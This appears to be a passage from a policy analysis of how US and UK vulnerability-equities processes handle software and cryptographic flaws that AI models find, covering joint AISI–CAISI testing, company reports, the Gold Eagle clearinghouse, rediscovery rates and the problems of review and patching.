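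An AISI tester who thought a flaw was being mishandled could report it to IPCO, which accepts serious concerns from anyone, including staff of the bodies it oversees. IPCO received only three new disclosures in 2024, none described as involving GCHQ or AISI. The commissioner could look into how GCHQ handled a flaw that had reached it, but a flaw that had never left AISI might be outside the commissioner's remit.

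### A flaw found in a joint test with CAISI

CAISI and AISI have already tested a model together on publicly known flaws. Suppose they next test one on software in current use, and AISI finds the missing check in its half of the test. AISI sends the exploit to CAISI under an agreement between the two governments, which in April 2024 signed a memorandum of understanding on testing AI models together.

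The American government now knows about the flaw, but the VEP may not cover it, because the charter's classified annex exempts flaws shared under a memorandum of understanding. It is unclear whether a memorandum on AI testing qualifies. If it does, Commerce would only have to report the exclusion to the chair of the ERB. In London, AISI has not told anyone at GCHQ, so the flaw has not entered the Equities Process. Both governments would hold a working attack on several million websites without having formally considered whether to tell the volunteers.

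This outcome could arise in good faith if each institute assumed that the other was dealing with the volunteers. Either institute could easily prevent it by reporting the flaw itself, and both have reason to want the flaw fixed.

The British exception for partners is narrower than the American one appears to be, because it applies only if the partner has already put the flaw through a similar review. Suppose CAISI finds the missing check and sends it to AISI, which tells the NCSC. If Commerce has not put the flaw through the VEP, GCHQ should carry out its own review. An official could easily wrongly assume that anything from an American agency had already been through the VEP.

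The exception clearly applies if the ERB considers the flaw, votes to retain it, and shares it with GCHQ in secret. GCHQ then does not have to review it again. But the American board counts harm to British hospitals only through its effect on relations with Britain, whereas under its own process GCHQ would consider that harm directly. The exception makes sense as a way to avoid duplicate work and to reassure allies that Britain will not give away their secrets, but in this case it would leave out the question that matters most to the British public, which is how much harm the flaw could do in Britain.

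If both institutes' staff read the same log on a shared system, neither institute has received the flaw from a partner. CAISI would have to disclose it quickly or submit it for review, while AISI would have whatever freedom it had before. The CIA might ask Commerce to hold off, and the American testers would have to wait for the board's decision. Their British colleagues could still tell the volunteers who maintain the software, which would end the argument in Washington because the vendor would then know about the flaw.

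AISI would probably hesitate to do this even if no rule prevented it. Allies generally expect to be asked before a recipient passes on their secrets, and IPCO's inspectors have described GCHQ handling requests from British and foreign partners to share GCHQ intelligence with others. If CAISI had supplied the flaw in confidence, AISI would be expected to ask first. If AISI had found the flaw independently, it would have a much stronger claim to decide for itself, but it might still hesitate if it wanted CAISI's help with the next test.

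The inspectors have found a similar problem with other material from allies. GCHQ must notify a judicial commissioner, or seek approval, when it obtains certain confidential or legally privileged information under its own warrants. The same information falls outside the commissioner's remit if it arrives in a foreign partner's report. GCHQ voluntarily treats both alike, and the commissioner has asked the government to write that practice into law. Oversight of shared flaws is somewhat stronger, because the 2022 regulations cover GCHQ's whole process, presumably including its use of the exceptions. But if a flaw passed only between AISI and CAISI, the commissioner's inspectors would have no reason to know about it.

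## Flaws that AI companies report to the government

A government can learn of a zero-day from a company's report, without doing any testing itself. Suppose an AI company runs its newest model on the web server's code, finds the missing check, and tells an American agency before it tells the volunteers who maintain the server. The agency then has a working attack on several million websites. Whether it could keep the flaw secret and use it for spying depends on whose product the flaw is in and on two phrases in the 2017 charter that don't quite match.

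### Finding a flaw and hearing about one

The charter's opening sentence applies the VEP when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw. But a later sentence describes the aim as disclosing flaws "discovered by the USG" (the US government), and the definition of "newly discovered" also refers to the government finding the flaw. A lawyer could therefore argue that the VEP covers only flaws that government staff and contractors find, so the board would never consider an AI company's report.

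The rest of the charter fits the wider phrase better. Its classified annex has exemptions for flaws that the government buys or receives from allies, which would be pointless if the process covered only flaws the government discovered itself. The 2010 policy also included flaws that companies reported.

Section 5.3 of the charter requires agencies to safeguard other people's findings and encourage their disclosure. The more natural reading is that this governs how agencies treat a report, while the VEP still applies if the flaw meets the entry threshold. An official might instead conclude that a reported flaw still belongs to whoever found it, so the government has no decision to make. But an agency can encourage a company to tell the volunteers without telling them itself, and the duty to encourage disclosure does not clearly stop the agency from using the flaw in the meantime.

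The British process has the same ambiguity between the flaws that GCHQ discovers and those it merely knows about.

### When the flaw is in the company's own product

Suppose instead that the company reports a flaw in its own AI agent that lets a malicious web page steal a user's files. The company already knows about the flaw, so the flaw counts as "publicly known" under the charter and never enters the VEP. *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (MDL, 2017) quotes the White House's 2017 fact sheet, which described the VEP as deciding whether to "notify a private company" about a flaw in its product, whereas here the company has notified the government.

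The government therefore can't retain the flaw in the charter's sense, but it could use the flaw until users are safe, and no board would weigh that decision. It would have little time if the product runs on the company's own computers, where one repair protects everyone. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day. If customers have to install the patch themselves, the government could have months, as the NHS learned from WannaCry. A cautious company could fix the flaw before reporting it, or leave the exploit out of its report.

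Officials could also ask the company to delay the patch. The charter gives them no power to require a delay, but a company that wants government approval for its next model might find it hard to refuse. A delay would have the same effect as a decision to retain the flaw. Because the vendor knows about the flaw, though, the agencies that defend networks would have no right to vote on the delay.

### When the flaw is in someone else's product

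The volunteers who maintain the web server don't know about the missing check, so the company's report falls within the VEP under the charter's wider phrase. The agency must either tell the volunteers quickly or submit the flaw for review. The public charter has no exemption from retention for flaws that outsiders report, so the board could in principle vote to keep this one secret.

The flaw would be unusually risky for the government to keep secret, because someone outside the government has already found it with a model that other people may soon be able to use. The company can end the secrecy at any time by writing to the volunteers who maintain the server. It can also check whether the server was ever patched, so it might work out that the government had not passed on its report. Under Annex B, board members consider how industry would react if it learned that the government had known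 about a flaw. In this case, AI companies might stop reporting flaws.

The company may stay silent without meaning to help anyone spy, though. It might reasonably assume that the agency has passed the report on. It might also have asked for confidentiality to protect an unreleased model, and the agency could then argue that this request amounts to a partner agreement under the classified annex, which would take the flaw out of review. The company could avoid this by stating in its report the date on which it will contact the volunteers.

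### Gold Eagle

The government now invites AI companies to report flaws. Section 2(d) of the June 2026 executive order, in the text the White House posted, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, which take part voluntarily. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate and "deconflict" scans for software vulnerabilities, discover and validate vulnerabilities, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. "Deconflict" presumably means stopping several teams from searching the same code.

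The White House launched the AI clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, according to Hsiao's *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists the participants as the White House, CISA, the Treasury, the Defense Department, and open-source organisations and infrastructure companies that the administration did not name. Both government and industry submit findings. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes.

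CISA and the Treasury released a reporting tool in August. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, says it is designed to identify duplicate reports and help with validation. If three companies' models all find the same missing check, the tool should spare volunteers from reading three reports of it.

The duplicates could also help officials in an equities process decide whether to retain a flaw. They have to estimate how likely someone else is to find it, and they have had little data. A clearinghouse that receives the same flaw from two companies in one month can measure rediscovery directly. The ERB could compare new submissions with the flaws it has retained to learn when a company has found one of them. But someone would have to search the companies' reports on behalf of an intelligence agency, and companies that joined to get software fixed might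 object. The government has not announced either use.

Most submissions probably never need to go through the VEP. Gold Eagle exists to get flaws repaired, so a flaw that its staff promptly pass to the vendor should fall within the charter's exemption for rapid disclosure, at least if checking a company's report counts as security research. Ranking the flaws complicates this, because staff who deal with the most dangerous ones first will leave others waiting, and a flaw that has waited two months no longer qualifies for the exemption. Whichever agency holds it should then submit it to the VEP. As a result, the flaws that go to the board might be the ones that Gold Eagle considered least urgent.

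The order does not bar the government from using the flaws that companies submit for spying or attack. Section 3 makes the government's early access to models subject to "use" and nondisclosure requirements, which protect the developer's property, but Section 2(d) has no equivalent for submitted flaws. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not rely on it to sue if the NSA exploited its report. Other laws, or the terms companies accept when they join, may restrict the government, but it does not appear to have published any such terms.

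It is also unclear how much the NSA sees. The order gives it a consulting role in setting up the clearinghouse, which does not amount to running it or having access to every report. NSA staff who defend military networks have a good reason to want the reports, since those networks may run the same web server. Their colleagues who break into foreign networks would also find the reports useful, and the government has not described any barrier between the two groups. The best protection against that use may be that Gold Eagle is voluntary. If a company found out that the NSA had used its report this way, other companies would have a strong reason to stop submitting theirs. This protection is limited because the company might never find out.

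Most published criticism of Gold Eagle has been about whether it can get flaws fixed. Hsiao reported that analysts doubted this more than its ability to find more flaws, and it has no power to make vendors act. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first. Slow repairs would also matter for spying. Once Gold Eagle has told the volunteers about the missing check, the flaw is outside the VEP, but the server remains open to attack until someone writes a patch and operators install it. If repairs are slow, the government will have a growing list of flaws that vendors know about, that attackers can still use, and that no equities process covers.

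### The weaknesses in cryptography

Gold Eagle is for software vulnerabilities, but the most serious discovery AI companies have reported this year was in mathematics. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

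The missing check is a mistake in one program, and the volunteers can correct it. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects every program that uses the algorithm, however carefully written, and the remedy is to replace the algorithm in all of them. Many websites, for example, rely on elliptic curves. A site publishes a point on a curve, calculated from a secret number, and anyone who can work back from the point to the number can impersonate the site. For a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best publicly known method on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new method took, say, 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, although the attack would still be far too slow to use.

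On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The companies had not yet described the discoveries publicly. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. President Trump had already ordered a faster move in June, in Executive Order 14412. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods that it does not approve for government use, including some that websites widely use.

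Officials had in effect shared only a mitigation, and readers immediately began guessing the reason for the advice. Soghoian (2026) collected reactions in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list of unwanted algorithms that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main method, were affected. Rob Joyce, who published the 2017 charter as White House cybersecurity coordinator, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

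Investors also guessed, and the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated effort by the government and the companies to calm people down. Anthropic had added to the confusion on 30 November by publishing a different result, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to systems in use. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies confirmed in their statement that their models had found the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning.

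### Whether the VEP covers mathematics

Soghoian, who thinks the VEP leans too far toward secrecy, writes that it probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The charter's definition of a vulnerability supports this view, since it concerns weaknesses in information systems, and a method of solving equations is not a weakness in any particular system. The White House's description refers to a private company and a "product or service", which also suggests that the drafters were thinking of ordinary software.

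However, the charter requires anyone who finds a vulnerability in a cryptographic function that the NSA has certified or approved, in hardware or software, to report it to the NSA, which takes responsibility for it and submits it to the VEP. The drafters clearly expected some cryptographic flaws to go through the process, though they may have meant only programming mistakes in encryption products. But a weak algorithm also affects every product that uses it correctly, and users whose messages can be read are harmed whether the fault is in the code or the mathematics. The effect on real systems therefore seems a better test than where the fault lies, although the charter's text does not settle the question.

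Even if the VEP covers mathematics, the special rule applies only to algorithms that the NSA has certified or approved, and nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. It is arguable whether P-256, for example, still counts as "approved", because the NSA once approved it for some classified information but later dropped it in favour of larger curves. If it does not, whichever agency received the companies' report would have to submit the flaw itself.

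Where the rule does apply, it gives the NSA a lot of control. The agency would submit the flaw, keep the records as secretariat, and influence the Defense Department's vote, while employing the people with the most to gain from a secret way to read encrypted messages. The drafters had a sensible reason for this, since the NSA relies on the algorithms it approves to protect American secrets and so has more to lose than most agencies if a hostile state finds the weakness. In December it warned the operators of classified networks. Neither the companies' statement nor Caputo and colleagues' account of the week mentions the VEP, so it is unclear whether the board was involved in that decision.

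### Who the vendor of a standard is

Both the VEP's entry threshold and a decision to disclose require a vendor, but an algorithm has no vendor in the usual sense.

The obvious candidate is NIST, which writes the civilian standards that many products follow. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) describe it as the de facto international source of cryptographic standards, with no credible alternative, even after Edward Snowden's leaks showed in 2013 that the NSA had subverted one of them. That standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, was for generating random numbers, and the subversion made supposedly secure messages easy to decrypt. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the standard and formally withdrew it seven months later, which is the closest equivalent to a patch for a standard and something only NIST could do.

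If NIST counts as the vendor, however, a weakness could be "publicly known" because one federal agency had told another, even though no company using the algorithm knew about it. CAISI is part of NIST, so if its testers found such a weakness, the vendor would arguably have known from the start, and the flaw would never qualify for review.

The better candidates are the companies and volunteers who build the algorithm into their products, since they must replace it. But there are thousands of them, in many countries, and nobody can tell them all in confidence. In December the government and the AI companies seem to have told a few in advance and given everyone else general advice. Eight large technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the NSA's guidance on the day it came out. Tangermann (2026) reports in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that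 the NSA credited the AI laboratories with engaging the government to "responsibly disclose" their discoveries. Security researchers normally use that phrase for telling the vendor, but here it meant telling a government whose agencies also break codes.

It is unclear whether NIST has acted on the private reports. In its statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it was confident in the post-quantum standards after assessing research that Anthropic had reported, and urged organisations to switch to them faster. Soghoian thinks NIST was referring to the research Anthropic published in November, and notes that NIST did not name any algorithm or explain whether RSA or P-256 was affected. NIST also promised an earlier date for retiring the older algorithms, which may be the most useful disclosure available to product makers who have not had a private briefing.

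### Keeping a weakness secret while everyone moves

There is a good defensive argument for withholding the details, because operators need time to replace an algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what is wrong, and even they expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems, having previously planned to take several years. If they published the method now, criminals and hostile states could start working on an attack long before most organisations had finished migrating. Soghoian adds that a rushed migration can bring down important systems, which is a reason to give operators as much warning as possible.

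The same secrecy would also suit an agency that wanted to exploit the weakness. The companies' statement does not limit what the government may do with their findings. If the NSA could turn the discovery into a practical attack, it could sincerely advise everyone to upgrade while using the attack against foreign networks that were slow to do so, or against messages it had recorded years ago. Outsiders could not tell from its behaviour whether it was doing this. They also cannot tell how long the government knew before it warned the public, because the companies have not published the dates.

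Soghoian also suggests that the NSA, which claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, may have found these weaknesses long ago and kept them secret, though no public evidence shows this. If it did, Soghoian argues, the government could have spared everyone a hurried and expensive migration by disclosing them earlier, and people outside the intelligence agencies should have had a say in the decision. At the least, it would be a reason to settle, before the next discovery, whether the VEP covers mathematics.

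AI companies' precautions may also make secret knowledge of a weakness more valuable. The companies are strengthening their models' safeguards to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That should slow criminals down but also make it harder for independent researchers to rediscover a weakness that the government knows about. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack put any system in use at risk.

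On 7 December, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the NSA was considering limits on the use of AI in cryptography research. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI had already cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Limits might prevent some dangerous methods from spreading, but they would also leave fewer people outside government able to find a weakness that an intelligence agency had decided to keep secret.

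## Why AI-scale discovery strains case-by-case review

A board that meets monthly can give a weakness in cryptography all the time it needs because such weaknesses are rare, but ordinary software flaws are no longer rare. The "flood" that Healey and Daniel warned about strains a process that reviews flaws one at a time in four ways. Officials may receive more flaws than they can review. Other people may soon find the flaws that the government keeps. Experts have to check what a model reports before anyone can sensibly act on it, and vendors may never fix what the government discloses. There is less point in keeping a flaw that others will soon find, but there is also less to gain from disclosing one that nobody will patch.

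### More flaws than officials can review

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. In the year to 2 November 2026 it reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, partly through security firms that it hires. That is about 130 times the only published count from the US government's VEP, which is 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's total includes minor flaws and some false alarms, while the VEP's leaves out flaws that agencies reported quickly without review. But the gap is too wide for those differences to explain.

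The rest of the industry has seen a similar rise. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study with three co-authors from NIST, counted new entries in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. There were 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly figure nearly quadrupled between January and October 2026, to 16,949. For high-severity and critical flaws, The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of about 1,500 that 21 organisations reported in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery.

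It is harder to say how much of the rise is due to AI, since fewer than 3 percent of the 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder and most name no tool. More importantly, most of these flaws never go through an equities process. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors' entries about their own software grew 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for entries from outsiders. A vendor that scans its own code has no reason to consult a government about the flaws it finds. The totals therefore show what a capable model can do when used on real software, but the number of flaws that government testers find remains secret.

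The board meets once a month, and in a full working day it could give 20 disputed flaws about 24 minutes each. If testing produces 30 disputed flaws a month, the backlog grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year. A flaw that arrives then waits six months (120 ÷ 20). If testing produces 100 a month, the backlog after a year is 960 and the wait is four years. During the wait, the volunteers who maintain the web server would not know about the missing check, and the hospitals that run the server would be as exposed as if the board had decided to retain the flaw.

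The board only sees cases that agencies dispute, though, and those may be few. If agencies agree on 95 of every 100 submissions, the board could handle 400 submissions a month. The staff who read them would struggle much sooner. At 100 submissions a month, about five arrive each business day, and each stays open for the five business days that agencies have to claim an equity. Each of the ten agencies would have about 25 flaws to assess at any time. An agency that has no time to read a submission will not object to it, so the defenders could lose cases without arguing them.

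The board also has to reassess every retained flaw each year. If it received only 10 disputed flaws a month, half of what it can handle, and kept three of them, it would have 13 cases a month in the second year and 22 in the fifth, assuming none of the retained flaws had lapsed. It would then fall behind even if new submissions never increased.

A testing body that uses the charter's exemption for rapid disclosure adds nothing to the review queue, however many flaws it finds. Volume is therefore mainly a problem for flaws that someone in government wants to keep secret, and for flaws that a testing body intends to disclose but lacks the capacity to process.

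### How soon somebody else finds the same flaw

The case for keeping a flaw depends heavily on how long it stays secret. A simple model puts the chance that another party finds it within *t* years at 1 − e^(−λt), where λ (lambda) is the average number of times a year that somebody would find it. The formula comes from dividing a year into many short intervals, each with the same small chance of discovery. As the intervals get shorter, the chance that nobody finds the flaw that year approaches e^(−λ). The model assumes that the chance of discovery stays constant over time and that discoveries are independent of one another. Both assumptions are doubtful when everybody uses the same few AI models.

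The older estimates of λ date from 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon 2017), a RAND study, examined 207 exploits that a private research group had built up between 2002 and 2016, treating the group as a stand-in for a state's hackers. In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.7 percent of the flaws the group held, and in a typical 90 days less than 1 percent. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

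In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris got a higher figure by counting how often two different people reported the same serious flaw to a vendor. Of more than 2,600 flaws, 12.7 percent had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. The paper's first version put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three points higher, partly because Google's own testing system had filed some of the duplicates.

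These studies measured different things, and both probably undercounted rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could count duplicate reports only until the vendor released a patch, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. RAND could count only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of retention worry more about a hostile state finding the same flaw and using it secretly. Some people in the trade also thought RAND's figures were too reassuring. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average shelf life closer to one year.

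All of this predates models that can find flaws on their own. In 2026, people who maintain widely used software describe more bug reports and more duplicates. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that his team received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now receives five to ten a day. Tarreau adds that every day two people using slightly different tools report the same bug, which "never happened before". By May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, was complaining of "enormous duplication", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The kernel's documentation now warns that several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered bugs at once, often on the same day. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list* quotes him as calling bugs found with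 AI "pretty much by definition not secret".

Other projects also report duplicate discoveries. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026) wrote that independent groups were reporting the same flaw to the Linux company Red Hat during the embargo, the period when finder and vendor keep the details private. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing program Samba, estimated in the same discussion that people had reported "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. In October, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported one flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

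However, a writer signing as "ROI AI" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) says they sent about a dozen reports to one major project without being told that any was a duplicate. Both this account and one developer's estimate of "maybe a third" are weak evidence. The Linux kernel may also attract more AI-assisted bug hunters than any other program, so its duplicates could overstate the rate for an obscure industrial controller. Nobody seems to have published a measured yearly rate for 2026 that could replace RAND's 5.7 percent.

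Reports of old bugs give a rough idea of the change. Lbath and colleagues found that people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. If the number of such flaws still hidden has barely changed, each one's chance of discovery has risen by about the same factor. Applying that increase to RAND's rate gives a yearly chance of about 30 to 48 percent. The calculation is crude because it applies a recent increase to a rate from 2002–2016, and because outside the Linux kernel the age of the faulty code is known for only 2 or 3 percent of entries. But it concerns long-lived flaws, which looked safe to keep based on RAND's figures.

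The table shows what different rates would mean for the web server flaw. It uses Herr and colleagues' duplicate rates as yearly rates, as they do when comparing their results with RAND's.

| Assumption | λ per year | Chance of rediscovery in a month | Chance in a year | Time until the chance reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's yearly rate, from Ablon | 0.059 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 22 months |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 0.136 | 1.1% | 12.7% | 9 months |
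| Herr and colleagues, Android | 0.247 | 2.0% | 21.9% | 5 months |
| Average life of one year, as Brown suggested | 1 | 8% | 63% | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Average life of three months (invented) | 4 | 28% | 98% | 10 days |

Suppose that officials value a year of reading the foreign ministry's files at 10 points, and put the harm at 100 points if somebody else finds the missing check while it is still secret. At RAND's rate, the expected harm over a year is 5.7 points, so keeping the flaw looks worthwhile. At 12.7 percent, it is 12.7 points, so disclosure looks better. The flaw's expected value to the CIA also falls as λ rises, because the volunteers may learn of it from another finder and patch it. If flaws last a year on average, the CIA can expect under eight months of use in that year, worth 6.3 points, against 63 points of expected harm. This calculation overstates the harm because it counts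 every finder as hostile. An honest finder would tell the volunteers, and the CIA would only lose its access.

λ can also jump when a developer releases the model that found the flaw. If RAND's old rate holds for one month before the release and λ is 1 for the other eleven, the chance of rediscovery by the time of the board's yearly reassessment is 60 percent, not the 5.7 percent on which it voted.

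Restricting a model delays this jump, but not for long. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public because of its hacking ability, but gave about 50 organisations access and announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more would join them. Lbath and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download reach the scores of closed ones on security benchmarks about eight months later. One downloadable model, GLM 5.3, came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test on browser flaws, GLM 5.3 built a complete exploit in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview.

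### Checking what a model reports

Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how many flaws it can report. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "candidates" as every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before any checking. Claude had produced 37,966 candidates by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 94 percent of those as real.

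The accuracy of reports varies greatly. According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5 percent of those sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were valid in 2025, compared with 97 percent at wolfSSL, an encryption library. By October 2026, curl's maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports. So false alarms are becoming less of a problem, at least with the best models.

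Exaggerated severity ratings are a more stubborn problem. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, covers 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and that people then assessed. Of these, 91 percent were real but only 62 percent deserved the rating. AISI's engineers saw similar exaggeration when models reviewed the code of the institute's own research platform. An inflated rating distorts both sides of an equities debate, because it makes a flaw look more dangerous to the defenders and more useful to the spies. The board could spend its 24 minutes debating a flaw that matters little to either side.

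Better accuracy saves little work if engineers still check every report. If CAISI's model reported 300 flaws and five engineers each checked one a day, the checks would take 60 working days whether 15 of the reports were real or 285. With accurate reports, CAISI could skip the checks and send everything to the vendors, as Anthropic has done with 3,225 findings, in some cases because maintainers asked for them unchecked. If CAISI checked them all, its engineers would finish only 35 by the end of the seventh business day, the charter's target for telling a vendor after a decision to disclose. It would be hard to say that CAISI was disclosing the other 265 rapidly, so they might have to go to the secretariat, where other agencies' experts would check them again.

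Outsiders have reason to be careful with these percentages because the firms that produced them work for Anthropic. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to the company's refusal to release details. Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding (7,349 by November), so anyone can check details released later against the original record. The fingerprints make later changes to a finding detectable, but they do not show that the unpublished findings are real.

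### Reports that nobody fixes

Schneier also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported, or 12 percent. Some reports were recent, and the usual deadline is 90 days. But Anthropic said in May that maintainers were badly short of time and that some had asked it to slow down. Many maintainers are volunteers.

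The way flaws are reported seems to make a big difference to whether they get fixed. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that send flaws to outside maintainers. Programmes that sent reports in bulk, including one that began before AI models could do this work, had 5 to 26 percent of the flaws fixed. Those that sent fewer, carefully prepared reports had a much larger share fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, reported 376 flaws between 2019 and 2021, and vendors fixed 351 of them. The comparison is imperfect because the programmes looked at different software and found flaws of different severity.

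This changes the calculation for the web server. At the Android rate, a year of secrecy causes 21.9 points of expected harm and yields 8.9 points of intelligence. That comparison assumed that disclosure would prevent all the harm. If the volunteers fix only a quarter of the flaws reported to them, and half of the operators install the patch in time, disclosure prevents an eighth of the harm, or 2.7 points, which is less than the intelligence is worth and supports the CIA's case for keeping the flaw. If they fix 93 percent, as Project Zero's vendors did, disclosure prevents 10.2 points, slightly more than the intelligence is worth. An agency that discloses one well-documented flaw is in Project Zero's position, though an official who wants to keep the flaw could quote the figure for bulk reports. A low rate of repair is also partly the fault of whoever sends the reports.

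Models have also made it much quicker to work out an attack from a patch. In demonstrations that Lbath and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours, and GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each came out. Users are much slower to protect themselves. Organisations had fully dealt with only 26 percent of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025, according to Verizon figures that the study cites. Bagnall sees this as an argument for having everyone release a patch on the same day, even if keeping the flaw secret beforehand is no longer realistic.

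It is less clear that real attackers have sped up. Google's analysts think AI is changing the pace of exploitation too. But Lbath and colleagues, using CISA's catalogue of flaws under attack, found that the typical gap between a flaw's publication and its listing there had stayed at two to five days every year since 2022. Typical repair times under coordinated disclosure had also changed little, staying at 96 to 119 days every year since 2016. The catalogue includes only attacks that somebody notices, so it would miss those of a careful intelligence service.

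### Whether cheap discovery favours disclosure

One argument for disclosing nearly every flaw is that AI makes replacements easy to find. If a model can find a way into the foreign ministry's web server overnight, the CIA gives up little by reporting the flaw, because it can find another next week. Agencies would then rarely have reason to argue for keeping a flaw secret, which would remove much of the need for an equities process.

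The argument depends on flaws being plentiful in the software the ministry runs. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic set 45 cooperating agents to work on 15 open-source projects, and they kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. Lbath and colleagues also saw no sign in the public records that flaws were running out. But if flaws are that plentiful, a criminal group can also find another one next week, and patching the missing check protects the hospitals less than it seemed to. Ablon made this point in 2017 as a possible reason for retention. If flaws are scarce, each patch does a lot of good, but the CIA can't easily replace what it gives up. Easy discovery therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself, because abundance reduces both what the CIA loses by disclosing a flaw and what the hospitals gain from the patch.

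Vendors may settle the question, because they have the same tools and can use them on all of their code at once. Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. If other well-funded vendors do the same, flaws in their products should become scarcer, and each disclosure will then matter more. Small volunteer projects may still have many flaws for years. So the argument for disclosing nearly everything is probably strongest for products with an owner who will act on the report, and weakest for neglected ones, where losing one flaw would make little difference to the CIA or a criminal.

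Easier discovery could also make agencies want more flaws. Consider an intelligence agency that needs 20 working exploits at all times. At RAND's rate, it loses about one a year to rediscovery and must replace it. If flaws last a year on average, it needs 20 replacements a year, and if they last three months, it needs 80. Each replacement is a new submission to the board, so a higher rediscovery rate (λ) makes the queue longer. Delays would also matter more to the agency, since a flaw with an average life of three months has a 28 percent chance of rediscovery during a month's wait. The agency would have a strong motive to ask for approval in batches or find an exemption.

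The agency holds 20 flaws at a time in each version, but when λ is 4, somebody else finds one of them about 80 times a year, up from about once. The public's risk would grow, and a board that votes on one flaw at a time might not notice. IPCO's inspectors had the same worry about GCHQ.

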